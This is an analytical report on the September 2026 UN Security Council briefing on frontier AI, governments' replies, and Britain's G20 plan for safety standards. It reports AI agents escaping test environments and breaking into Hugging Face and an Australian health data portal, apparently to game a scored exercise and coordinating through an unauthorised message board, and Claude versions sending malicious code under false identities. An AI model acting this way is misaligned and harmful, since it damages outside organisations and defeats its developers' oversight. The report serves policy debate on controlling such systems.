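# How Security Council members responded to the September 2026 AI briefing, and Britain's plan for international safety standards

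## The session of 23 September 2026 and what the Security Council can do

The Security Council is the United Nations body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members and can make decisions that every UN member state must carry out, which the General Assembly cannot do. On 23 September 2026 the Council met in New York to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A scientist and three company executives spoke first, and the member governments replied. Much of the discussion concerned loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

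In their replies, the governments differed on who should make rules for AI. France wanted states to write them together within the UN. Britain planned to pursue common standards through the Group of 20 large economies (G20). It takes over the group's rotating one-year presidency for 2027, which will let it set the agenda and host the leaders' summit. The United States warned against letting dialogue turn into global governance. Russia held that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, while China asked for cooperation that gave development as much weight as security. Two days before the session, a group of governments had issued a declaration, "A call for control of frontier AI models".

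### The meeting and its speakers

France chaired the Security Council in September 2026. The chair, called the presidency, rotates monthly, and governments commonly use their month to hold an event on a subject of their choice. France called a ministerial-level briefing titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" and scheduled it for the week when heads of government and ministers come to New York for the General Assembly. The French foreign minister chaired the briefing, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University.

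In a briefing, guests speak first, followed only by Council members, whereas in an open debate any other UN member may also ask to speak. Open debates can therefore run long. South Korea held one on AI in September 2025, and the recording of the first sitting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), lasts a little over three hours; the Council had to resume the next day for another three. France's choice of a briefing kept most of the world's governments out of the discussion but left more time for the guests.

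The guests had no vote and could not propose a text. They attended under a rule of procedure that lets the Council invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. A French official gave the order of speakers a day ahead, in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The first was to be Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), which the General Assembly created to give all states the same evidence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would follow. The speakers by video link would be Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

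No Chinese company spoke. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI developers, was on the French official's list. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the same four names, and no others, in its account of the guests' speeches. The absence matters for common standards because the companies that would have to apply them are mostly American and Chinese.

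Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent and can veto decisions: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, records who represented them and outlines what they said. Foreign Minister Barrot spoke for France, Foreign Secretary Miliband for Britain, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, for the United States. China sent its permanent representative to the UN, Fu Cong, and Russia sent a deputy permanent representative. So only two of the five sent a foreign minister to a meeting that France had intended for ministers. Rank is a crude measure of interest in a week when ministers are busy, but it fits the governments' positions.

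The other ten seats belong to elected members, which serve two-year terms and have no veto. In 2026 Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia were in their second year, and Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia were in their first. The first five would leave the Council at the end of December, three months after the session.

### The incidents behind it

The meeting followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into the systems of outside organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, a figure from Hugging Face's own reconstruction. Anthropic had reported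 four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. As the General Assembly opened, the UN Scientific Panel described the July break-in, including an unauthorised message board the agents had used to coordinate, so governments had an account from a UN body as well as from the companies.

Two of the guests had been on opposite sides of that attack. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with AI. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported, awkwardly for American policy, that the company had relied on a Chinese model because that model faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

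Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed another case on the day of the session. He told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and reached non-public as well as public material. The site held health statistics, and a headline on iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) described it as a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The announcement came about three months after the intrusion. Such delays are one reason for the interest in incident reporting, which means telling governments or a shared body when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.

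These cases gave the session its urgency. They show that agents have acted outside the bounds their developers set and that the developers did not always stop them in time, but they do not show a system that people were permanently unable to stop. Bengio told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He also responded to the suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, saying that independent experts had validated the behaviour.

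### What the speakers asked of governments

All four guests agreed on incident reporting, according to Xinhua. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism, Altman and Amodei wanted fast notification, and Delangue suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did. Altman and Amodei also asked for common methods of testing models. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Bengio went further on independent safety assessment and, Stanciuc reported, called for frontier AI to be licensed.

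### Earlier meetings, and what was new

The Council had held three formal meetings on AI before this one, each convened by the country then holding the presidency. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, recorded in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) that Britain convened the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. The American meeting took place on 19 December, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken due to preside. South Korea convened the third, an open debate held on 24 and 25 September 2025. Members had also organised informal meetings under the Arria formula, which lets them discuss a subject outside the Council's official proceedings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation.

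The Council held its 2024 and 2025 meetings on AI under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a broad agenda item that it uses for many themes. The item does not commit members to anything or set up a regular review. Whether the Council returns to AI depends largely on which country holds the monthly presidency and what that government wants to use it for.

The Council had also heard from an AI executive before, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the 2023 meeting alongside Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That meeting covered the risks and rewards of generative AI, and the headline on the UN's account of it, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, gave prominence to hate speech and disinformation, which are harms that people do with AI. The September 2026 session was the Council's first to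 focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

The older concerns remained despite that shift. *Security Council LIVE* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that the Council met again on 24 November 2026 to discuss AI and drones in war, and that Secretary-General António Guterres told ambassadors "killer robots must have no place in our future". Autonomous weapons are an easier fit for a body that deals with armed conflict. When a commercial model escapes a test and enters a hospital database, no army is involved and there may be no hostile intent, and members disagree about whether the Council should deal with such cases at all.

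### How the Council makes a binding decision

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation. To use them, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace", or that a state has already broken the peace or committed aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice a situation qualifies when enough members vote that it does. The Council has applied the phrase well beyond war between states. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, so a lack of hostile intent would not rule out a similar finding about AI. Members would still have to be persuaded that the danger was grave enough and that the Council was the right body to address it.

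Once the Council has made that finding, it may recommend a course of action or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as sanctions, and Article 42 covers military action. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, which makes decisions binding in a way that recommendations are not. The wording of a resolution usually shows which one the Council has adopted. "Decides" signals an obligation, while "calls upon" or "encourages" ordinarily does not. If a Council decision conflicts with another treaty, the Charter obligation takes priority under Article 103.

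Most Council decisions concern a particular country or conflict, but some set general rules for all states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Resolution 1373 required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and it set up a committee to monitor compliance. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required them to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A resolution on frontier AI could take a similar form, for example by requiring every government to make developers on its territory report serious incidents.

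Such a resolution would bind states and apply to companies only through national law, which means American law for OpenAI and Anthropic and Chinese law for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The United States and China would have the most to implement, and either could veto the resolution.

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine of the fifteen votes. All other decisions need nine votes, with no permanent member voting against. The Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but by long practice an abstention does not block a resolution. The ten elected members could reach nine votes on their own, but a single permanent member could still veto a non-procedural decision. If all five permanent members are in favour, they need four elected members to join them.

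Holding a meeting is a procedural question that no permanent member can veto, so the Council could discuss AI safety in September 2026 despite deep disagreement about what to do. A permanent member could, however, veto a resolution setting binding rules. Kratsios told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Russia wanted controls decided nationally. Neither statement was a formal veto threat, and governments do change their minds after a disaster. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 only seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But given the positions the United States and Russia took in September 2026, a binding resolution on frontier AI was unlikely to pass.

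### Weaker outputs

The Council can express itself in several ways short of a binding decision. It can adopt a resolution that only makes recommendations. It can also issue a presidential statement, which the president reads out on the Council's behalf and becomes an official document. A presidential statement is not put to a vote but needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so an elected member can block it as effectively as a permanent member can. A press statement also needs general agreement but carries less weight.

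Even a non-binding statement can be hard for the Council to agree on. On 11 September 2026, twelve days before the AI session, it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly because of new language about technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The Council has had binding rules and a permanent committee on terrorism for a quarter of a century, but it had neither for AI safety.

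Members that cannot win over the whole Council may issue a joint statement. Slovenia did so on AI and international peace and security on 31 December 2025, at the end of its two-year term, with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. Legally, it was only a statement by four governments. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, treated it as a sign that the debate had moved from whether AI affects security to how the Council can respond.

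The briefing of 23 September is a weaker instrument still. Xinhua's report on the session describes speeches and appeals but mentions no adopted text. A briefing creates no obligations, but it leaves an official record of what each government said, which other governments can quote later, and it can help prepare a later text.

### Binding rules, voluntary standards and shared principles

Distinguishing three kinds of commitment makes the governments' replies easier to compare. A binding rule is one that states are legally obliged to follow under a treaty or a Security Council decision. A voluntary standard is an agreed method or benchmark that governments or companies may adopt but have no legal duty to. A shared principle is a broad aim, such as human control or transparency, and each party works out for itself what that aim requires.

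Incident reporting could be a principle, a standard or a binding rule. As a principle, it would mean that developers should be open about serious failures. As a standard, it would define what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity and what a report should contain, so that reports from California and Beijing were comparable. As a binding rule, it would require states to make their companies file those reports, perhaps within a fixed number of hours. Without the standard, the rule would be hard to apply because nobody could tell whether a company had broken it. Standards can also gain force over time, when a legislature writes them into law or a government refuses to buy products that don't meet them.

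Whether a commitment is binding is separate from whether anyone verifies it. Verification means that someone other than the state or company that made a promise checks whether it is being kept. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no verification system. Conversely, a company may volunteer for independent evaluation, in which outsiders test a model's abilities and safeguards, although no law requires it. This distinction matters for Amodei's proposal on biological weapons. Most states have already renounced such weapons by treaty, so a further promise not to develop them with AI would add little without a way to find out who was breaking it.

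Any group of governments can agree on a voluntary standard in any forum they choose. They need no finding under Article 39 and no vote in the Security Council, so the permanent members' veto does not apply.

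## Britain's plan to agree standards through the G20

Britain chose the G20 as the forum for agreeing international AI safety standards. Andy Burnham, its new prime minister, announced the plan in his first speech to the General Assembly on the evening of 22 September 2026. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband spoke in the Security Council the next day, but Britain did not ask the Council for a decision.

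### What Burnham and Miliband asked for

Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The standards were meant to secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare, and to make AI development safe. Transparency requires a company to disclose what it knows about a model. Access lets outsiders examine the model themselves, which is the only way a government can find something the company has missed or left out.

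Burnham cited Britain's connections to argue that it should be the broker. He called it America's closest ally, with deep ties to the European Union, and said it also worked with China, India and Brazil. He mentioned its seat on the Security Council and its membership of the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries. He also argued that decisions about the technology "must be taken by elected governments who serve working people". The Danish newspaper article *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026) reported his promise to put AI at the centre of the G20 year.

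Much of *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026) was about subjects other than AI standards. The prime minister spoke at length about Russian disinformation, warned that AI would multiply the threat from cyberattacks, and ordered work on a National Centre for Information Defence. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Britain was therefore moving closer to the United States on military AI in the same week that it asked for global standards, which President Trump had rejected from the same podium a few hours earlier.

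Miliband argued in the Council that governments need to see how frontier models are developed, and he spoke of model testing, transparency and resilience. The summer's incidents explain why he was interested in development as well as finished products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested at OpenAI. If governments first see a model on the day it is released, they will learn about such behaviour only if the company chooses to report it. Hits Radio reported that British officials had already told AI firms they expected full visibility of new models and had threatened legislation to get it.

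Testing and transparency both depend on the companies. Testing requires them to let outside experts use a model before the public does, with enough time and technical help to probe it properly. Transparency requires them to tell governments about risks they have found and about incidents they might prefer to keep quiet. Resilience is the ability of hospitals, power networks and government departments to withstand the failures and attacks that happen anyway. A country can build most of its own resilience without permission from OpenAI or the US or Chinese governments, so this part of the British agenda could go ahead even if the G20 agreed on nothing.

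### From New York to the "Manchester Compact"

The plan had little detail at first. On 23 September the government announced that the G20 leaders would meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The announcement, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (Cabinet Office, 2026), covered economic stability, jobs and investment in the region but did not mention AI. Five days later, at the Labour Party conference, Miliband included AI among his foreign-policy priorities, alongside Ukraine, climate and closer ties with the EU (*Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary*, 2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

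Two months after the Council session, ministers were still not ready to give details. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the Foreign Office whether the G20 year would cover the cybersecurity of AI models, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore replied for the department on 27 November but did not commit to any of them (*Artificial Intelligence*, UK Parliament, 2026). He said the full priorities would follow the Miami summit, which the United States is due to host in mid-December. He also said the purpose of tackling the most critical risks was "to drive adoption and enable growth", which is a sensible way to present safety to an economic forum, and perhaps to an American administration that dislikes the subject.

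Burnham was much more specific three days later, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI systems could improve themselves with little or no human involvement, and in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out what he wanted from the G20, a "Manchester Compact" on AI built around four guardrails:

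- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

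Some of these guardrails are much closer to becoming standards than others. Incident reporting could become a working standard fairly soon. Independent checking will take longer, because someone has to decide who counts as independent and what the company must show them. No developer can yet guarantee the first guardrail for its most capable systems, so a standard could only require evidence that the developer has looked for failures and has a way to intervene. The last guardrail is closer to a statement of purpose than to a standard.

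Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI that day, which he will chair. He asked the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, and he offered other countries the institute's expertise. He had spoken the previous Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman. The institute was also to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. Other governments will have very little time to study them before their leaders arrive, but the meeting matters more for finding out who objects to the standards than for agreeing them.

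Britain did not propose binding international rules, either through a treaty or through a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Burnham asked for "principles and standards" in New York and for "urgent international agreement" on guardrails in November. In diplomatic usage, a compact is normally a political commitment. The UN's 2018 Global Compact for Migration, for example, describes itself as not legally binding. The only legal compulsion Britain threatened was domestic legislation on transparency. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, had gone much further in September, calling for a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and for an international safety agency.

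### How the G20 produces a text

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders have also met since the 2008 financial crisis. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to the Cabinet Office, they account for 85% of world output and 75% of international trade. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so the country holding the presidency does much of the work that permanent staff would do in other international organisations.

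The G20 presidency has real influence over procedure but no power over what the other members accept. It chooses the year's priorities, decides which working groups meet and how often, chairs them, circulates the first drafts, and invites guest countries and organisations. It consults the previous and next hosts, an arrangement called the troika. In 2027 Britain's partners will be the United States and South Korea.

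A leaders' declaration takes most of the year to prepare. Officials from each member meet in working groups on subjects such as health, energy or the digital economy, and try to agree on text that their ministers can adopt. Finance ministries run a parallel track. Above the working groups, each leader has a personal envoy, called a sherpa, who negotiates the declaration itself and handles whatever the ministers could not resolve. The leaders usually see a nearly finished text. Britain's wording on frontier AI therefore has to get through several rounds of negotiation before Burnham hosts the leaders in Manchester. Britain may also have to rebuild parts of this process, because the United States promised a pared-down G20 for its own year.

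The G20 has no rule for taking a vote, so it works by consensus, and a text goes forward when no member objects strongly enough to stop it. Agreement is in one respect harder to reach than in the Security Council, because Argentina or Saudi Arabia can hold up a sentence as easily as the five permanent members can. But each member has less at stake, because the text will not bind it.

G20 presidencies have found ways around objections from individual members. At Hamburg in 2017, the leaders put the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in one paragraph and the other members' commitment to it in the next. When Russia and China rejected wording on Ukraine in 2023, India issued summaries in its own name after several ministerial meetings. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other members adopted a declaration over its objections.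 Such workarounds produce a document, but they would be a poor substitute for American support on AI standards, because the United States is the home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A G20 declaration has no legal force, even when every member supports it. Leaders do not sign it as a treaty, and parliaments do not ratify it. The verbs show how much political weight members intend to give each item. In a text on AI and data from South Africa's G20 presidency, the meeting "supported" the adoption of safe and trustworthy AI in the public sector, but only "in accordance with applicable legal frameworks", so no government had to change its law. The meeting "noted" a UNESCO toolkit and a set of data-governance priorities, which means only that it acknowledged they exist.

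The G20 has also agreed on AI safety before. At Osaka in 2019, its leaders welcomed AI principles based on the work of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The principles, which the leaders' declaration called non-binding, cover robustness, security, safety and accountability. The United States, China and Russia all accepted them. The Manchester Compact's principles would add little to these, except perhaps on human control, but its standards would be new.

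Only the five permanent members of the Security Council have their own G20 seats. Among the elected members of 2026, Denmark, Greece and Latvia are represented through the European Union, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia through the African Union. These six can try to shape their bloc's position but cannot object on their own. Bahrain, Colombia, Pakistan and Panama have no seat, either individually or through a bloc. Fourteen G20 countries, including India, Japan, Germany and Brazil, were not on the Council in September.

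### Testing before release, from a speech to a law

One measure that could go through this process is a requirement that outside experts test a frontier model before its developer releases it. Evaluators might try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, see whether its safeguards hold against a determined user, and check whether it stays within the limits of its task when it works alone. Miliband spoke of model testing in the Council in New York. The four guardrails set out in London in November are already less precise, because they call for independent checks on developers without saying when these should happen.

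The AI Security Institute would first have to turn it into a standard. The standard must define frontier models, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by what the models can do. It must also list the dangers to test for, set out what the evaluators get to see, and define release. A rule that applied only from release day would not have covered the July break-in, which brought the subject to the Council, and neither would one that exempted models a company uses only for its own research. A rule that applied earlier would cover more, but developers would probably resist it because it would extend to work they regard as secret.

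Even if Britain gets this right and puts the standard to a working group in early 2027, the presidency can guarantee a discussion but can't make American or Chinese officials accept the text, or even engage with it. A delegation that opposes the measure but wants to avoid a public quarrel can ask for more study, add "voluntary" and "as appropriate", or move the subject to a body that meets less often. The working group could then give ministers a paragraph that contains no commitment to testing.

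The sherpas would next have to fit that paragraph into the leaders' declaration. A strong version would commit the leaders to having independent experts test the most capable models before deployment. A weaker version would encourage developers to arrange such testing, and the weakest would only note the AI Security Institute's work. Newspapers could report any of the three as a deal on AI testing, but only the first would give governments much to implement. The measure would also have to compete with trade, debt and any war under way by November 2027, and a host may give up a sentence on one subject to save the declaration.

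Each member would then have to implement the standard domestically, though it would have no legal duty to do so. The EU is closest to doing this. Its AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, but it does not always require an outside examination before release. China requires some generative AI services to undergo a security assessment, with a strong emphasis on content, before they open to the public. The United States would ordinarily need an act of Congress to impose a general duty, and Britain would also need legislation. If most members pass laws and the United States does not, the standard will apply to American models only if their developers want to sell them abroad or agree to the tests anyway.

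A law could still fail in practice. Evaluators may get too few days with the model, or lack the internal records they need to understand its behaviour. They may find a serious problem and have no power to delay the release. The standard would have to state what happens after a bad result, which is probably its most contentious provision. Without it, a company could complete the test, announce that it had done so, and launch the model on schedule despite a bad result.

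### What Britain had told the Council before

Britain has raised AI in the Security Council for longer than any other member. It convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, which Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired. He called for global governance of the technology because "no country will be untouched by AI" and it "knows no borders" (Massoud, 2023, *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*). He expected AI to bring humanity immense gains and wanted it to be open, responsible, secure and resilient (Cleverly, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). He also invited leaders to a summit on AI safety in Britain that autumn.

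By September 2025 Labour was in power, and David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, spoke for Britain in the South Korean debate. *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'* (United Nations) records that speakers that day treated AI as a "double-edged sword" and dwelt on weapons and misuse as well as the benefits for peace and development. Lammy likewise saw uses for AI in peacekeeping, such as better logistics and earlier warning of violence, but worried about miscalculation in armed conflict. He also said that superintelligence was on the horizon, though this was not yet central to Britain's case.

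In 2026 Burnham and Miliband concentrated on the most capable models and on whether governments can see what is happening inside the companies that build them. Cleverly had offered values and a summit, whereas Burnham offered a year of negotiation towards standards, with access for outsiders. In 2023 the government presented AI companies mainly as partners in a light-touch system of regulation, but by the autumn of 2026 its officials were telling them to open up or face legislation.

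Some of this change predates Burnham. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called for global rules on AI in an essay that compared its danger with Hiroshima. According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, she argued that Britain was well placed to convene other countries because it had hosted the first AI Safety Summit. She also thought Britain should expect less from Washington, which was retreating from its role as a global referee. Burnham kept the argument that Britain should convene other countries, but his plan for it to act as an honest broker needs Washington to take part.

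Britain still prefers agreements without legal force. The summit that Cleverly announced met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul, where 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. Britain has tended to stay close to the United States. Both countries declined to sign the final declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025, and Britain also stayed out of the call of 21 September 2026.

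### What Britain brings

Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when it put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute's technical staff test models from the leading companies, sometimes before release, and it publishes software that other evaluators can use. Few governments have anything comparable. Britain can draw on these staff when it proposes a testing standard, because they have run the tests and know where companies and evaluators disagree.

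The institute works through agreements with the companies, which are free to refuse it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, told Hits Radio that its "special access to American AI models" was partly why the government would want to stay in step with the United States, though he urged Burnham to join the other governments' initiative anyway. Britain's authority on testing depends on this access. The government could put it at risk by legislating against the American companies' wishes or by annoying the US government. A statutory right to test would remove that dependence, at least for models sold in Britain.

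Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government later delayed the bill more than once. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers would seek agreement through the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law, although MPs were pressing for stronger oversight at home. The House of Commons committee that covers business and science had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October. Its questions included whether the law should require independent safety testing before deployment, and whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including evidence of loss of control.

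Britain has some reason to seek international agreement before legislating. A British law that differed from other countries' might lead the largest developers to launch elsewhere or withhold models from the institute. A bill written after a G20 agreement could copy the agreement's definitions. But every other government can reason the same way, and then none would legislate first. Britain would also be asking India or Brazil to support a test that it does not require at home. A short law on incident reporting, passed in early 2027, would have few drawbacks for Britain and would give its negotiators a domestic example to cite.

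The legislation now advancing, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and brings data centres and managed IT providers into scope. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham promised an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the rules, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said seemed to involve AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The bill places its duties on those who run the services, so a hospital would have to report an intrusion by an AI agent, but those duties would not require the agent's developer to report that it had lost control.

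### Whether the route can work

The best precedent for the British plan is financial regulation. When Britain last hosted the G20 leaders, in London in April 2009, they set up the Financial Stability Board, a small body in which regulators compare risks and coordinate their rules. The following year in Seoul, the leaders endorsed Basel III, a set of standards on how much capital banks must hold. Neither the endorsement nor the standards were binding, but most members wrote the standards into national law because their banks wanted access to one another's markets and because other regulators published reviews of who had complied. A testing standard for AI could spread in the same way if governments with attractive markets asked for it and developers preferred a single test to many different ones.

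The G20 also has the right members, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU, and they can take part without accepting the Security Council's authority over AI. Some members outside the American–Chinese rivalry have asked for an agreement unprompted. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told G20 leaders that AI needed a global framework based on transparency, human oversight and safeguards against misuse, a list close to Burnham's, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. Britain will also chair the G20 for a year, with officials meeting throughout, whereas France chaired the Council for a month.

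But finance had advantages that AI lacks. In 2009 the leaders faced a crisis, and their regulators already had legal powers over banks. The G20's later agreement on tax is a less encouraging precedent. In 2021 it backed a minimum tax of 15% on large companies, and dozens of countries legislated for it. The US Congress never did, and in January 2026 the United States secured an arrangement that exempts American multinationals from the tax's main charges. The main companies a frontier AI standard would cover are also largely American.

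Outside assessments agree that the positions of the United States and China make the plan difficult. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, judged that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs both countries on board. In March, Chatham House (2026) had argued that the political economy of AI made coordination "close to impossible" while both powers put national advantage first. The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico on 4 December, listed the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable.

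Washington and Beijing may want the same things on some points, so the plan may not fail completely. Neither gains from an AI agent that escapes a test and attacks a hospital. A shared definition of an incident, or a common method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, would reveal few secrets and create no new authority. If Britain keeps to proposals this modest, it has a fair chance of a text that both can accept. Rights of access would be much harder to agree on, because they would let foreign evaluators examine models that each government regards as a source of national power. Burnham's plan would lose most of its force without those rights.

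Another objection is that the timetable is too slow. Burnham said in November that models were advancing much faster than anyone expected and called for urgent agreement, but the summit due to adopt the compact will take place a year after he spoke. National laws would come even later. Britain could shorten the wait by asking ministers to adopt the incident-reporting standard in the spring, before the leaders' summit. It can also share the AI Security Institute's methods with any country that asks, since Burnham's offer of expertise does not depend on consensus.

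Countries outside the G20 also have a complaint, because most UN members have no seat there, yet an AI system that misbehaves can reach their networks as easily as Britain's. *The G20 and Global AI Governance* found that the emerging governance system did not yet meet the aspiration to be inclusive and equitable. Burnham has said that his plan would bring in initiatives from others, including Norway's. The country holding the G20 presidency may also invite guests, who can speak, but the members settle the text. Pakistan or Colombia could ignore a standard written without them, though in practice their companies may have to use it.

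If consensus fails, Britain could gather the governments that do agree and publish the standard with them, as a "coalition of the willing", the phrase used in the headline of the Enikos article. The group would have some leverage because the EU, Japan, India and Britain are large markets, and a developer might accept a test in order to sell to their governments. It would have no leverage over a model that an American or Chinese company keeps for its own use. In March, Chatham House advised preparing for an AI-driven crisis and working out beforehand how to pursue coordination in its aftermath. A finished standard, already tried out by the institute and a dozen governments, would be useful then even if the leaders in Manchester had only noted it.

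## France, the European members and the call for control of frontier AI

France wanted more from the UN than Britain did. Jean-Noël Barrot, its foreign minister, asked states to write the rules for frontier AI together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing it. Norway and Finland, which had no seat on the Council in 2026, had already gathered support for similar demands in the 21 September call. Three Council members (Denmark, Latvia and Bahrain) signed it, but France did not. In November France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which AI companies signed alongside governments.

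### Barrot's case for rules within the UN

Barrot gave his reasons in the chamber and again five weeks later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent. He began with the summer's incidents. He wrote that OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on, and that versions of Anthropic's Claude tried to send out malicious code under false identities. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, found a slightly different motive, as the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

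Barrot pointed out that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure. He added that governments knew only about the incidents reported to them, and that it would be naive to think they had heard of them all. The late disclosure of the Australian intrusion supports that point.

He called these events accidents but concluded that models acting outside their designers' limits are a real threat. France therefore judged the risk serious enough for the Security Council, though members disagree about whether such cases belong there.

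In the chamber Barrot made this a general principle, saying that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, as 尚 and 谭 reported. Governments could keep the two in step by spending more on assessment or by slowing development, and the reported remarks do not show which he preferred. France would find it much harder to slow development. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale in Europe, but no French or European law can stop a company in California from training the next one.

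The French case also covers deliberate misuse, because AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Someone who wanted to make a nerve agent or break into a power company used to need years of training or a skilled accomplice, and a capable model can supply part of that expertise. This argument is easier to make in the Security Council than the one about accidents, because the Council's Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

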